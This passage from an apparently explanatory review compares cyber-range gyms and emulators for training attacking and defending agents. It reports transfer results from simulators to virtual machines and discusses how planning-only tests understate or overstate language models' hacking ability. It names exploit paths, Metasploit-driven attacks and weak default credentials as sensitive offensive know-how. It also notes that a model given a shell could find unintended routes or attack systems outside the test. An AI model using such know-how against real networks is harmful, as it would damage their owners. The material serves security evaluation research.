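A rough calculation illustrates this. Let $c$ be the share of simulated attacks that the model wins, $e$ the chance that it could carry out a winning plan with its own commands, and $u$ the chance that it would find some other way in whenever the listed approach fails. If the real network otherwise behaves like the simulated one, the model's real success rate is

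$$R = ce + (1 - ce)u.$$

The numbers below are invented. Model A is good at choosing from the list, and model B is not.

| | Simulator score ($c$) | Real success with weak command skills ($e$ = 0.5, $u$ = 0.2) | Real success with strong command skills ($e$ = 0.9, $u$ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 56% | 92% |
| Model B | 30% | 32% | 71% |

If the models have weak command skills, the simulator greatly overstates model A's ability and is about right for model B. If they have strong command skills, it is about right for model A and greatly understates model B's ability. The ranking can also change if only model B has strong command skills. Model B then does better on the real network, 71% to 56%, even though its simulator score is a third of model A's.

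A low score in a simulator is weak evidence that a model is safe. The models that never tried an exploit in CAGE Challenge 4 may have been unable to plan an attack, or they may have mishandled the ten-action format. To rule out dangerous abilities, a developer would need to test the same models with access to a shell.

### The case for planning-only tests

A test of planning arguably doesn't have to measure anything else. A simulator that supplies every command removes one source of failure, which makes it easier to see whether a model can explore a network and order its steps sensibly. It also needs few resources to run and can't damage a real system. Ondřej and colleagues could change every address while keeping everything else fixed, which would take far more work on virtual machines.

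Planning ability also matters in practice when the tools already exist. A person with working programs for each stage of an attack might need a language model only to direct those programs, as in Incalmo. The model's inability to write an exploit then matters little, and a planning score is closer to the right measure.

This is a good defence of the tests as long as anyone reporting the results makes clear that they came from a simulation. Zhang and colleagues write that advanced language models can complete network intrusions when the pattern across machines is regular. That is accurate for a text game with three actions, but a reader who sees only that sentence could easily think the models broke into computers. It would be more useful to write that the models took over every machine in a 12-machine simulation that supplied the exploits.

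Planning tests also need to be hard enough that better planners can score higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, already gets the maximum score on both *DefenderBench* networks, so a better planner could improve only by taking fewer steps. Randomly generated networks would leave more room for improvement and be harder to memorise. The 40-host networks in NASimJax, which were hard for trained policies, are one candidate.

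## How emulation modes turn abstract actions into real commands

One assumption behind any simulator score is that a real network would respond as the simulated one did. Emulation modes test this assumption by having a program carry out each of the agent's choices on virtual machines, where success depends on how real software responds.

### The translation code

An emulation mode needs its own version of everything in the simulator. Standen and colleagues define each CybORG action both as a change to the simulator's stored state and as a command with parameters for the emulator. Each machine's entry in their scenario files lists its operating system, services and users for the simulator, and names a disk image (a saved copy of a complete machine) for the emulator to start.

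Code has to translate between the simulated and emulated versions in three places. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) names these parts in its design for Cyberwheel, a gym from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A scenario converter turns the description of the network into instructions for building it. An action controller sends commands to the attacker's and defender's machines. An observation converter turns the resulting logs into the row of numbers that the agent expects.

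The observation converter is necessary because a trained neural network has a fixed number of inputs, each with a fixed meaning. If the fourteenth input is 1 whenever a certain machine runs SSH, the converter has to find SSH in the output of a real scan and set that input to 1. It discards any output the simulator doesn't represent, which may include the software's version number or an unusual error message.

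### One exploit in NASimEmu

Suppose an agent in NASimEmu has found a Linux machine running the ProFTPD file server behind a machine it already controls. It picks the ProFTPD exploit. Going by Janisch and colleagues' description, this is what follows:

1. The agent outputs its choice, which consists of an exploit and a target machine.
2. NASimEmu looks up the exploit in a table that links it to one Metasploit module, a ready-made attack on a ProFTPD flaw from 2015.
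3. NASimEmu fills in the target's details and sends the command to Metasploit, which runs on a separate attacker machine.
4. Metasploit sends the traffic through the captured machine that first discovered the target. NASimEmu set up this route automatically.
5. The module attacks the running service, which may or may not let it in.
6. NASimEmu reads Metasploit's log and, if the attack worked, changes the target's access level in the observation from "none" to "user".

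The agent decides only in the first step. Janisch and colleagues chose the tool and the module in advance, and their code handles the settings and the route and reads the result.

The scans do a similar amount of work for the agent. On the rebuilt Equifax network, an attacker with a shell had to recognise a Struts application behind a Tomcat server. NASimEmu's service scan handles this kind of recognition itself. Drupal, PhpWiki and WordPress all use port 80, the standard web port, so a list of open ports doesn't show which one is installed. When the scan finds a web server, it can connect and check. A subnet scan sends pings from a captured machine, which works on both Linux and Windows because both include the ping program. A process scan does nothing in the 2023 version because there are no processes for it to find.

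An agent can't add exploits to this list. To add one, a programmer has to write scripts that install and start the vulnerable service, a procedure for detecting it, and code that runs the attack and interprets the log. Metasploit also has to contain a suitable module. One of the emulator's six services, the database program MySQL, has no exploit.

### CybORG and PenGym

CybORG's emulator ran on Amazon Web Services, which rents out virtual machines. It logged in to a gateway server in a private part of the cloud and from there created the subnets, routes and machines in the scenario file. It could run several copies of a scenario at once. Metasploit carried out the attacks, and the emulator could connect to Velociraptor, a tool security teams use to inspect computers remotely. A single action might involve more than one tool, so the emulator filtered and merged the results into one observation.

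CybORG left the agent more to decide than NASimEmu does. In the first test scenario, the attacking agent had to choose each action and its parameters, and it had to set up its own route past the firewall. However, a filter blocked any parameter the agent had not yet come across, so the agent could not make the mistake of attacking an address it had not discovered.

The original NASim has no emulator. NASimEmu adds one, and so does PenGym, from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and KDDI Research. *PenGym*, by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, describes a system that reads NASim's scenario files and builds matching virtual machines with KVM, the virtualisation software in Linux. It uses Nmap for service, operating system and subnet scans, and Metasploit for exploits and privilege escalations. For a process scan, it runs "ps", the standard Linux command for listing running programs.

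To save time, Nguyen and colleagues used Nmap's fastest timing setting. An attacker worried about detection would probably scan more slowly, but a PenGym agent cannot choose a slower scan. This does not disadvantage the agent, because the network has no defender.

PenGym also trains agents on the virtual machines, whereas NASimEmu uses its emulator mainly to test agents trained in the simulator. Training on virtual machines would normally be very slow, so PenGym stores the result of an action the first time the action succeeds and reuses that result afterwards. It keeps the stored results until all the training is over, but during testing it clears them after each run.

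Nguyen and colleagues argue that this doesn't reduce realism because a human tester would not repeat a successful action either. That is true within a single test. Training, however, consists of many separate attempts at the same network, and in each new attempt the agent starts with nothing and has to break in again. Suppose an exploit works 80% of the time. Over 1,000 real uses, it would fail about 200 times. If PenGym reuses the first success, the exploit can fail only before that success, and the expected number of failures in the whole of training is

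$$\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.25.$$

An agent trained this way would see the exploit succeed almost every time. After the first success, PenGym behaves much like a simulator whose results came from real machines.

The stored results probably explain why PenGym is not much slower than NASim. Nguyen's master's thesis on the same system, *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), reports that training on the most complicated scenario took about 17,000 seconds in PenGym and 14,000 in NASim. The gap would be far larger if every exploit took the three to five seconds that Schwartz measured.

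### CyGIL's recorded simulator

The developers of CyGIL, at Canada's defence research agency, start with an emulator and generate the simulator from recordings of it. The usual order is to write a simulator and then build an emulator to match. CyGIL's developers argue that a network is too complex for experts to write all of a simulator's rules correctly by hand.

Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, used an emulated network of nine machines in four subnets, running on one laptop. The agent plays an attacker who already controls one machine and wants to take over the domain controller, the server that manages the organisation's accounts. Caldera, MITRE's attack tool, carries out the agent's actions. The agent has 16 techniques, which become several hundred actions once the possible parameters are included. Half of the techniques are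 ways of moving to another machine or copying tools to it. Li and colleagues point out that simulators often reduce these to one action called "lateral movement", even though each has its own requirements and effects.

They recorded 157,000 steps on the emulated network, some by agents acting at random and some by agents in training. The simulator is essentially a table of counts from this recording. If an agent observes $o$ and takes action $a$, the chance that its next observation is $o'$ is

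$$P_a(o, o') = \frac{\text{times } a \text{ led from } o \text{ to } o'}{\text{times an agent took } a \text{ after observing } o}.$$

For example, if agents in the same situation tried an exploit 50 times and it worked 40 times, the simulator gives the exploit an 80% chance of success in that situation.

Training on recorded attempts partly solves the problem of agents retrying failed exploits. If an exploit never works on a particular machine, every recorded attempt will have failed, and an agent trained on the recording will learn to stop trying it there. But the recorded counts describe only one network, so an agent attacking a different one needs either a new recording or a way to find out for itself which machines are immune.

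The recording also lacks any action that nobody tried in a given situation. To get more variety, Li and colleagues changed the rewards during recording. For instance, moving to another machine often failed, so they raised the reward for success so that agents would keep trying and find more routes.

Training with the DQN algorithm took nine days on the emulated network and about 17 minutes in the generated simulator, roughly 750 times as fast. This excludes the recording, which would take just over a week for 157,000 steps at four seconds a step, the rate in CSET's example. The method therefore saves a lot of time only if someone wants to compare many agents on the same network, because the recording uses up most of the time saved on a single training run.

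### Cyberwheel and the defender's side

Cyberwheel is the only one of the five systems that focuses on training defenders. Its emulator uses Firewheel, a platform from Sandia National Laboratories for building large virtual networks.

The scripted attacker takes its commands from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests that each reproduce one attack technique. At a stage such as privilege escalation, it looks for a technique that fits the stage, the machine's operating system and one of the machine's known vulnerabilities. Each technique comes with a list of commands, so the same technique can update the simulator or be run on a real machine.

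The defender can set up, isolate or remove decoys, and can isolate or restore ordinary machines. Each action carries an immediate penalty and a recurring one, such as the continuing penalty for keeping a machine offline. The defender sees alerts from simulated detection tools, which may miss attacks or raise false alarms. Oesch and colleagues chose this design so that the agent could work with the alert systems organisations already have.

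| | Machines | What carries out the actions | Agent's choices | Side that learns | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CybORG (2021 version) | Virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | Metasploit, Velociraptor, direct commands | Eight attacker actions and their parameters | Attacker in the test, though the design allows both | Simulator only |
| NASimEmu | VirtualBox machines | Metasploit | A scan, exploit or privilege escalation, and a target | Attacker | Yes |
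| PenGym | KVM machines | Nmap, Metasploit, "ps" | NASim's actions | Attacker | Yes |
| CyGIL | Virtual machines on a laptop | Caldera | 16 techniques and their parameters | Attacker in the test, though the design allows both | No release known |
| Cyberwheel | Firewheel network | Scripted commands | Decoys, isolation, restoring machines | Defender | Simulator public in 2024 |

In 2024, Oesch and colleagues listed moving trained defenders from the simulator to the emulator as future work. By September 2026, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues had described Cyberwheel in *The MAL Simulator* as a simulator with an emulation platform, although they considered its defender too limited for their purposes.

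### The availability of CybORG's emulator

Researchers have often cited CybORG's emulator when explaining why they used its simulator. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), who trained defenders for the second CAGE Challenge, wrote in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* that CybORG minimises the reality gap by combining a simulator with an emulator on Amazon's cloud. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) also says that trained agents can be tested on the emulator's virtual machines. Tholl and colleagues describe CybORG as supporting emulation too, and in May 2026 *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* still described it as a gym with both modes.

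Most people who use CybORG have never had access to the emulator. In their 2023 review, Vyas and colleagues list CybORG among the open-source gyms but note that its emulation is closed source. Janisch and colleagues write that the developers never published the emulator and confirmed by email that they had stopped working on it.

These accounts are compatible. Standen and colleagues ran trained agents on the emulator in 2021, so it existed, and the developers could have kept it private and later abandoned it. The claim that they abandoned it rests on a private email reported by a rival project, NASimEmu, and one of NASimEmu's selling points was the lack of a public alternative. But other evidence supports the claim. Nyberg and colleagues report that Cyberwheel's developers wanted to make up for the lack of public emulation tools in the CAGE environments, and there is no sign that CybORG's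 developers have released their emulator since.

Foley and colleagues tested their defenders in simulation, as did Tholl and colleagues. The emulator could therefore support their simulator results only if someone had run those defenders on it, or at least checked the same scenario and actions there.

The 2021 tests couldn't provide that check either, because they used an attacker, two target machines and eight attacker actions, while the CAGE Challenges have larger networks and a set of defender actions. Every new action needs its own real procedure, and some would be hard to write. For example, Tholl and colleagues' Patch action protects a machine, but the protection weakens with each attack. No ordinary command does that, so an emulator would have to either apply a real patch, whose protection wouldn't weaken this way, or artificially weaken the machine after each attack.

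Even researchers who have an emulated network don't always test their agents on it. Nyberg and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology built one in a cyber range called CRATE. The network was too slow for training, so they used data from it to set up a simulator and tested their attackers and defenders only there. They say that properly testing agents on the emulated network would be a major project in itself, with little precedent.

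### What stays the same on real machines

The main benefit of an emulation mode is that running an agent on emulated machines, which use real software, can expose faults in the simulator. A hand-written rule in the simulator may let through traffic that a real firewall would block, or return information that a real scan would not find. Nguyen found faults in how NASim modelled firewalls, scans and remote actions, and corrected them in a revised version of the simulator.

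The agent's task is the same in emulation as in simulation. A trained agent can take over a ProFTPD server in NASimEmu without any information about ProFTPD, Metasploit or Linux. If Janisch and colleagues renamed the exploit "action 7", the agent would behave the same way.

For a language model, this means that an emulation mode tests only part of what it would need on a real network. In the calculation in the previous section, $c$ was the share of simulated attacks that a model wins, and $e$ was the chance that it could carry out a winning plan with its own commands. On emulated machines with a fixed list, the framework supplies the commands. If $f$ is the chance that the framework carries out a winning plan correctly, and no retries are possible, the model's success rate is about

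$$c \times f.$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $f = 0.9$, the model wins 81% of the time. Its ability to write the commands itself doesn't affect this score, because $e$ doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who saw only that a language model had "compromised real machines" 81% of the time could easily mistake the score for evidence that it can write those commands.

Errors in the framework can also worsen the agent's results. If NASimEmu parsed a log incorrectly and missed a successful attack, it would report a failure to the agent, which could not check the log itself. Standen and colleagues attribute some of their agents' failures to problems in the code connecting the agent to the emulator.

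Janisch and colleagues say that running a simulator-trained agent on virtual machines verifies that their abstraction is realistic. The test does show that NASimEmu's list contains enough information to drive real tools against real services, but they built the machines to match the list. Every exploitable service is there because the agent has an exploit for it, and the scan is already set up to recognise it. An agent's success on this network is weak evidence that the same list would be very useful on an ordinary company's network, where the weaknesses may be of kinds it doesn't cover.

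Saika and colleagues leave the agent even less to decide. They want one policy to work in several gyms, so their agent chooses only which machine to attack next, or does nothing. A wrapper works out which stage of the attack that machine has reached and translates the choice into an action that the gym accepts. If NASim's emulation is running, a second layer turns that action into a Metasploit command. This is a sensible way to move a policy between gyms, but code outside the policy supplies most of each command that reaches a machine.

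### The comparison with human operators

One reply is that professionals also work from ready-made actions. Few penetration testers write an exploit for a well-known flaw when Metasploit already has one. Caldera formats and launches commands for its human users, and Li and colleagues note that the expert's remaining job is to select each one. CyGIL gives the same tool to an agent and lets it choose the commands. On this view, choosing well from a list is most of the skill, and a test that supplies the commands is close to how people work.

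This is a good reply when the whole system is being judged. An organisation that plans to use a trained agent with Caldera should test the two together, and whether the agent could manage without Caldera is irrelevant to that test.

The comparison with human testers who use automation is less convincing as a defence of conclusions about the agent alone. When the automation doesn't work, a human tester can stop using it and read the log, change a setting, try another tool or write a short script, but an agent in NASimEmu can only pick again from the same list of actions. Metasploit's library also has far more than five exploits, so a person using it still has to find a suitable module and work out its settings, which is much of what NASimEmu does for the agent.

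The systems differ in how much of this work they leave to the agent. In CybORG's first scenario and in CyGIL, the agent has to choose parameters, and a wrong one can make an otherwise good action fail. This makes the task closer to using a professional tool than it would be if the agent chose only an exploit and a target. But none of the five systems lets the agent write a command that the system's developers had not prepared.

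### Replacing the action list with a shell

Developers could test whether a language model can write the commands itself by keeping the virtual machines and removing most of the code that translates actions into commands. NASimEmu's attacker machine already runs Kali Linux with Metasploit, and a model could type commands there directly. Standen and colleagues thought people might eventually work alongside the agents in CybORG's emulator, which would require much the same access.

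The model would then receive the raw output of each command, without a flag showing whether it worked. Developers would also have to turn off the automated help hidden behind the list of actions. For example, if NASimEmu kept setting up routes automatically, the test would skip one of the harder parts of attacking an internal machine. PenGym would need to run each command instead of reusing stored results, because a model could write the same attack in many ways.

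Steps would no longer be a good measure of effort, because one command may finish instantly, another may run for an hour, and a third may wait forever for input. A limit on time, cost or the number of commands would make more sense than NASimEmu's limit of 20 steps.

Scoring would have to change as well. A gym with a fixed list of actions can award points whenever one of them succeeds, as PenGym does. A model with a shell may do things the gym can't identify, so the gym needs proof of success that doesn't depend on the method. NASimEmu already has this, because each sensitive machine has a file containing a unique string that only a privileged user can read. If the model reports the correct string, it has reached the data, whichever commands it used.

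A model with a shell might well reach its goal by a route the developers never intended. NASimEmu's Metasploitable machines may have weaknesses outside the action list. These don't matter while an agent can use only the listed actions, but a model with a shell could exploit any of them. It could also try common passwords. In CybORG's test network, the Windows server accepted "vagrant" as both username and password. Finding such a weakness would be a real success for the model, but the task would no longer match the simulated one, so developers would have to check the machines for easy ways in before comparing scores.

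Testers would also have to cut the test network off from the internet and from their own systems so the model couldn't attack computers outside the test. They would need to rebuild the machines after every run in case the model had left changes behind.

The defender's role would need a larger redesign. Instead of a row of alerts and a "restore" action, a model would need access to logs, a way to search them, and administrator tools for stopping programs, changing firewall rules and reinstalling machines. It could then lock out legitimate users or delete something important by mistake, so the test would need to include users whose work it could interrupt.

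The old action list would still be useful for comparison. Developers could test the same model on the same virtual machines twice, once with the list and once with a shell. If the model succeeded with the list but failed with the shell, they could read its shell commands to see whether it had chosen a bad plan or had been unable to carry out a good one.

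## Whether agents trained in simulation work on emulated networks

Attacking agents trained in a simulator often succeed on virtual machines built to match it, but some fail almost every time. Researchers call moving an agent out of the simulator sim-to-real transfer, even when the "real" network is emulated. The transfer is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training. The agent still picks from its list of actions, but whether each one works now depends on real software.

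### Attackers on matching virtual machines

Standen and colleagues trained attackers in CybORG's simulator to take full control of a Windows server, which requires at least seven steps. Each agent trained for up to 2,500 episodes of at most 20 steps, stopping once it took over the server within ten steps. Every training run reached that point. The team then ran 21 of the trained agents ten times each on virtual machines.

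The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%. Almost half of the agents succeeded every time, and four never did. Without those four, the success rate is 139 of 170, or 82%.

Luck in individual runs can't explain this spread. If every agent had a 66% chance of success in each run, only about one in 60 would succeed in all ten runs, and about one in 50,000 would fail all ten. Most of the difference must come from the policies the agents learned, even though they all had the same design and trained in the same simulator.

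In one failed run, the agent never set up a route past the firewall. Standen and colleagues think it had probably learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that was missing from the emulator's. The detail was present throughout training, so the problem would not have shown up in the simulator. They took the consistent failures as a sign that the simulator needed correcting.

Some of the policies may also have been unreliable in the simulator. Training stopped after one quick success, and the paper doesn't report how often the finished agents succeeded in repeated simulator runs. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the 34% failure rate comes from the move to virtual machines.

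The NASimEmu test covered a single run. Janisch and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 4,684 parameters, on two kinds of simulated network. They then ran it on ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own computer.

The agent broke into the entry machine through WordPress, scanned from there and found four more machines in two subnets. After several attempts, it captured one through its ProFTPD file server but found nothing valuable. It then moved to the other subnet, exploited Drupal on a machine there, and gained full privileges through a flaw in the Linux kernel. It recovered the sensitive file at step 17. The published log leaves out a few pointless process scans.

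The last machine also ran MySQL, as every sensitive machine in these scenarios does. An agent can learn in the simulator that MySQL marks sensitive machines and use this on the virtual machines, because the same scenario description generates both networks. On a company's network, MySQL would be a much less reliable sign of valuable data.

One success in one run shows that transfer is possible but is little evidence of how often it works. Even an agent that succeeds only 25% of the time could produce this result. The run is also weak evidence about unfamiliar networks, because the main text and the logged command refer to a kind of network that the agent had trained on. However, the appendix also refers to a kind that it had not trained on.

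### When the simulator's rules are wrong

The clearest failures come from PenGym. Nguyen trained agents in the original NASim, in a corrected version, and on PenGym's virtual machines. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Half of them also used replay, learning repeatedly from stored past steps.

The largest network had 16 machines and 192 actions. Nguyen tested five agents for each training environment and method, running each agent ten times on the virtual machines with a limit of 2,000 steps per run.

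| Where the agents trained | Q-learning: success rate and average steps | Q-learning with replay: success rate and average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original NASim | 2%, 1,982.6 steps | 0%, 2,000 steps |
| Corrected NASim | 100%, 25.9 steps | 100%, 30.9 steps |
| PenGym's virtual machines | 100%, 24.5 steps | 100%, 22.9 steps |

The top-left averages correspond to one success in 50 runs, after 1,130 steps. A program that tries every possible action reached the goal in 681 steps. Yet the agents trained in the original simulator had succeeded there every time, in an average of 23 to 27 steps.

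Nguyen traced the failures to three errors in NASim:

- An attacker on the internet could exploit a service in a directly connected subnet even if the firewall blocked that service.
- Scans ignored the firewall too. A machine that accepted only web traffic from the internet would also reveal its FTP file server.
- An attacker could launch a remote exploit from a machine against that same machine.

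The first error probably did the most damage, because it gave attackers a shortcut into the simulated network. On the virtual machines, the firewall blocked that shortcut. An agent that looks up its next move in a table tends to repeat a failed exploit, as the NASimEmu agent did. The NASimEmu agent's failures were temporary, but retrying will not get traffic through a firewall that blocks it.

The errors had little effect on the smallest network, which had three machines. In Nguyen's preliminary test, agents trained in the original NASim needed an average of 6.6 steps in the simulator and 7 on the virtual machines. With eight machines, they needed an average of 21.2 steps in the simulator and 213.8 on the virtual machines.

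The comparison is fairly well controlled because the original and corrected simulators used the same adapted scenarios. The difference between 0–2% and 100% therefore comes from the three corrections taken together. Nguyen doesn't report results with only one correction made.

However, the 100% result depends on how closely the simulator matched the virtual machines. Nguyen replaced NASim's Windows software with Linux software and set the success probability of every exploit to 0.999999. One privilege escalation in NASim attacks Tomcat, but Nguyen knew of no way to gain full privileges directly through Tomcat, so PenGym uses a flaw in another program. After a successful exploit, PenGym also gives the agent details of the machine's services and operating system, because NASim does. Agents trained in a simulator without this matching would probably do worse.

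Li and colleagues generated CyGIL's simulator from recordings instead of writing its rules by hand, and agents could train in it in minutes instead of days. The agents then ran on the emulated network without further training. In more than 50 test episodes, they all carried out the best known attack, which requires at least six different actions in the right order and repeating some that fail.

That is the best transfer result of the four systems, but it came from the least demanding test, because the recording was made on the same nine machines that the agents later attacked. Some of the recording came from agents that were already learning to attack the network, so it probably contained most or all of the steps needed to win. The result shows that agents can train on a recording of a network instead of the network itself.

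CyGIL's simulator also sometimes gave erratic scores to fully trained agents that performed well on the emulated network. This happened because the recording included crashes and resets of virtual machines, and these rare events occurred more often in the simulator than on the emulated network. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating policies on the emulated network is important too.

### Defenders facing false alarms

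The KTH researchers had called testing on an emulated network a major project in itself, and they have since done it. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested simulator-trained defenders on 37 virtual machines. They ran 134 two-hour episodes, using an automated tool called Lore as the attacker.

The network had simulated employees who sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, and an administrator who occasionally logged in to other machines. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It lost points for as long as Lore controlled a machine, and also while a machine was shut down or blocked. Blocking a machine deducted half as many points as shutting it down.

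Nyberg and colleagues trained two defenders on 2 million simulated steps each, with varied attackers and network layouts. One trained with accurate alerts, and the other with 1% rates of false and missed alerts. For comparison, they tested a fixed rule that responds to every alert, a defender that does nothing, and five people with experience of analysing logs, who had the same two actions.

| Defender, with simulated employees present | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
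|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Fixed rule | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Trained with false and missed alerts | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| People | −2,956 | −2,875 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The guided attacker heads for a payroll server and ignores machines off its route, while the exploratory one picks its targets more randomly.

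The defender trained with accurate alerts did worse than the fixed rule against both attackers. In its simulator, an alert always meant an attack. Nyberg and colleagues estimated that the average probability of a false alert on the cyber range was 3.3% per time step for each type of attack step when employees were active, and 1.7% when they were not. The defender shut down or blocked so many machines that its own actions caused most of its lost points. Training with 1% false alerts made the other defender much more cautious, even though the rate on the range was higher.

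Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender. This attacker captured few valuable machines, and the scoring heavily penalized taking machines offline. The better of the two trained defenders reduced the points lost to the attack from 2,883 to 1,655, but lost 4,157 points through its own actions. Damage from the attack would have to count about 3.4 times as much for this defender to match the score for doing nothing.

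Against the exploratory attacker, the same defender did better than doing nothing, but the size of its lead is uncertain because its scores had a standard deviation of 4,745 and each combination of defender, attacker and setting had only about eight episodes. Its lead over the fixed rule against the guided attacker is much clearer.

People did best overall because they were better at avoiding false alerts. Their averages are rough, since only three people faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one. Still, a trained policy that beats a simple rule may perform much worse than a person could with the same controls.

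The experiment compares defenders with one another on the cyber range, but it doesn't measure how far each defender's score fell between the simulator and the range. It provides some evidence that the policies could handle small changes to the network. Nyberg and colleagues removed some machines at random before each episode, and this had no significant effect on any defender's score. However, the guided attacker never targeted those machines, so larger changes might have had more effect.

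Virtual machines also introduced problems. A fault stopped Lore from attacking properly, and the researchers assumed that the defenders were blocking it. They found the fault only when they compared those results with the results for a defender that did nothing. An early version of the blocking action also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. Simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers disabled that behaviour.

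Throughout the evaluation, the machine where Lore started mistakenly had no monitoring software, so the defender could neither see what happened on it nor shut it down. In the simulator, a defender could block an attacker completely. The mistake made the emulated test harder in this respect than the researchers had intended, and some of the defenders' losses may come from it rather than from their training.

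### Moving a policy between simulators

Moving an agent between two simulators takes less work than moving it to virtual machines but raises some of the same problems. A policy trained in one simulator may receive different observations in another, even if it needs to carry out a similar attack. Saika and colleagues trained attacking agents in Cyberwheel and moved them to NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim without retraining them.

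They tried two ways to align the simulators. The first is a hand-written translation that describes each machine by the stage the attack has reached on it. The second adds an encoder, a small neural network that converts these descriptions into a common numerical form. Another network learns to identify which simulator each description came from, while the encoder learns to make this difficult. The encoder trains on observations that random agents collected in both simulators. "Zero-shot" here therefore means that the policy does not train in the new simulator, although the encoder has trained on data from it.

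| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel, where the policy trained | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not applicable | 0.2% | 0% |
| No alignment | 21.7% | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Translation only | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

The Cyberwheel figures come from the NetSecGame experiment, which used 500 episodes for each of three random seeds. The 45.2% is far above chance, so some useful learning clearly carried over. But in NetSecGame, the simpler method won slightly more often than the method with the encoder.

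Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder reduced the gap in win rate between the two simulators from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. The gap shrank because the policy's win rate in Cyberwheel fell from 99.1% to 60.5%. The encoder did not make the policy a better attacker in NetSecGame.

In CyberBattleSim, the policy did almost nothing and captured no machines when it had only the translation. With the encoder as well, it won all 20 episodes, where a win meant controlling eight of the 12 machines in the chain. Its true success rate is probably above 86%, since a policy with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of winning all 20.

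It is harder to tell how much of this success is due to the policy, because the policy only selects a machine and the translation code does everything else. During the first two stages of an attack in CyberBattleSim, the code does the same thing whichever machine the policy selects. The random baseline seems to have chosen from CyberBattleSim's own actions, without the translation code. A better baseline would have selected machines at random and used the same translation code.

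The paper also looks at NASim's emulation mode, but it does not report whether the transferred attackers succeeded there. It compares how often they used each of five types of action with how often a policy running on the emulator did. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of type $i$ among the two policies' actions, and $M_i$ is the average of those shares, then

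$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The result is zero if the two policies use each type equally often. It was 0.087 for the policy transferred from Cyberwheel and 0.085 for one transferred from NetSecGame, compared with 0.111 for the original Cyberwheel policy. Saika and colleagues take this as evidence that the policies could work on real systems.

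This is weak support, because the measure doesn't account for the order of actions or their targets. Suppose one attacker scans a machine, exploits it and then raises its privileges, while another tries the same actions in reverse order. The divergence between them is zero, but the second attacker's first action fails because it has no access yet. An attacker could also use the right mix of actions on the wrong machines.

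Saika and colleagues leave full tests on the emulator to future work. They expect problems with mismatched exploit versions, delayed or indirect evidence of whether an action worked, and services that behave differently between attempts. The 45.2% and 100% figures come from simulators, and the paper has no equivalent figure for virtual machines.

### Changing the logs while keeping the attack fixed

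When an agent moves to a new network, the machines, software, attacker and observations may all change at once, so if its score falls, it can be hard to tell why. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the attack and the defender's rules of conduct fixed while changing the environment, then measuring each part of the defender's performance separately.

An evaluation can be described as $\langle A, E, O, \pi, P \rangle$, where $A$ is the attack, $E$ the environment, $O$ the observations, $\pi$ the agent and $P$ the rules it must follow. A transfer test keeps $A$, $\pi$ and $P$ the same and changes $E$, which also changes $O$. ARENA sorts failures into four kinds: the agent writes an invalid report, links an event to something its evidence doesn't support, uses too many queries, or breaks a rule.

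The experiment used a ransomware attack with five malicious events, three unrelated events and three harmless events that look suspicious. It presented the same 11 events in the log formats of three security tools: Elastic, Splunk and osquery. The Elastic and Splunk versions keep each event in one record but name the fields differently. The osquery version puts a program and its network connection in separate rows, which an agent has to match by an identification number.

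The first test used two rule-based defenders. Both detected all five malicious events in every format but also flagged the three harmless lookalikes. They differed in grounding, which is whether a defender linked each malicious event to the program responsible. The simpler defender did this for all five events in Elastic and Splunk but only three in osquery, so its grounding score fell from 1.00 to 0.60. The other defender could match the separate rows and kept a score of 1.00.

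A test that measured only detection would have given both defenders a perfect score, even though one of them would not have known which program to stop in two cases. Measuring more than one outcome would also help when agents move from a simulator to virtual machines. In the PenGym experiment, the final success rate showed that the agents had failed, but Nguyen still had to work out which of the simulator's rules were wrong.

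Barbieri and colleagues also tested a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It detected and correctly linked all five malicious events in the Elastic and Splunk formats, but only one of the five in osquery, where it also exceeded the limit on how many records it could read. This was one optional run, and they say it isn't a ranking of the model. The format, the reading limit or chance could explain the drop. The model read prepared logs rather than defending a running network, so the run tested how well it interprets evidence.

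### How demanding the emulated tests were

A transfer test is more informative if the new network differs from the one used in training and if something on it opposes the agent. In most of the tests, the new network differed little from the training network and the agent faced little or no opposition.

| System | Emulated machines | How the training network related to the test network | Opponent | Test runs |
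|---|---|---|---|---|
| CybORG | An attacker's machine and two targets | Same scenario | None | 210 |
| NASimEmu | 10, including the router and attacker | Probably the same kind of network, with random variations | None | 1 |
| PenGym | Up to 16 | Same scenario | None | 50 for each training environment and method on the largest network |
| CyGIL | 9 | Recorded from the test network | None | More than 50 |
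| Nyberg and colleagues' defenders | 37 | Modelled on the test network, with varied layouts | Automated attacker | 134, including the comparison defenders |

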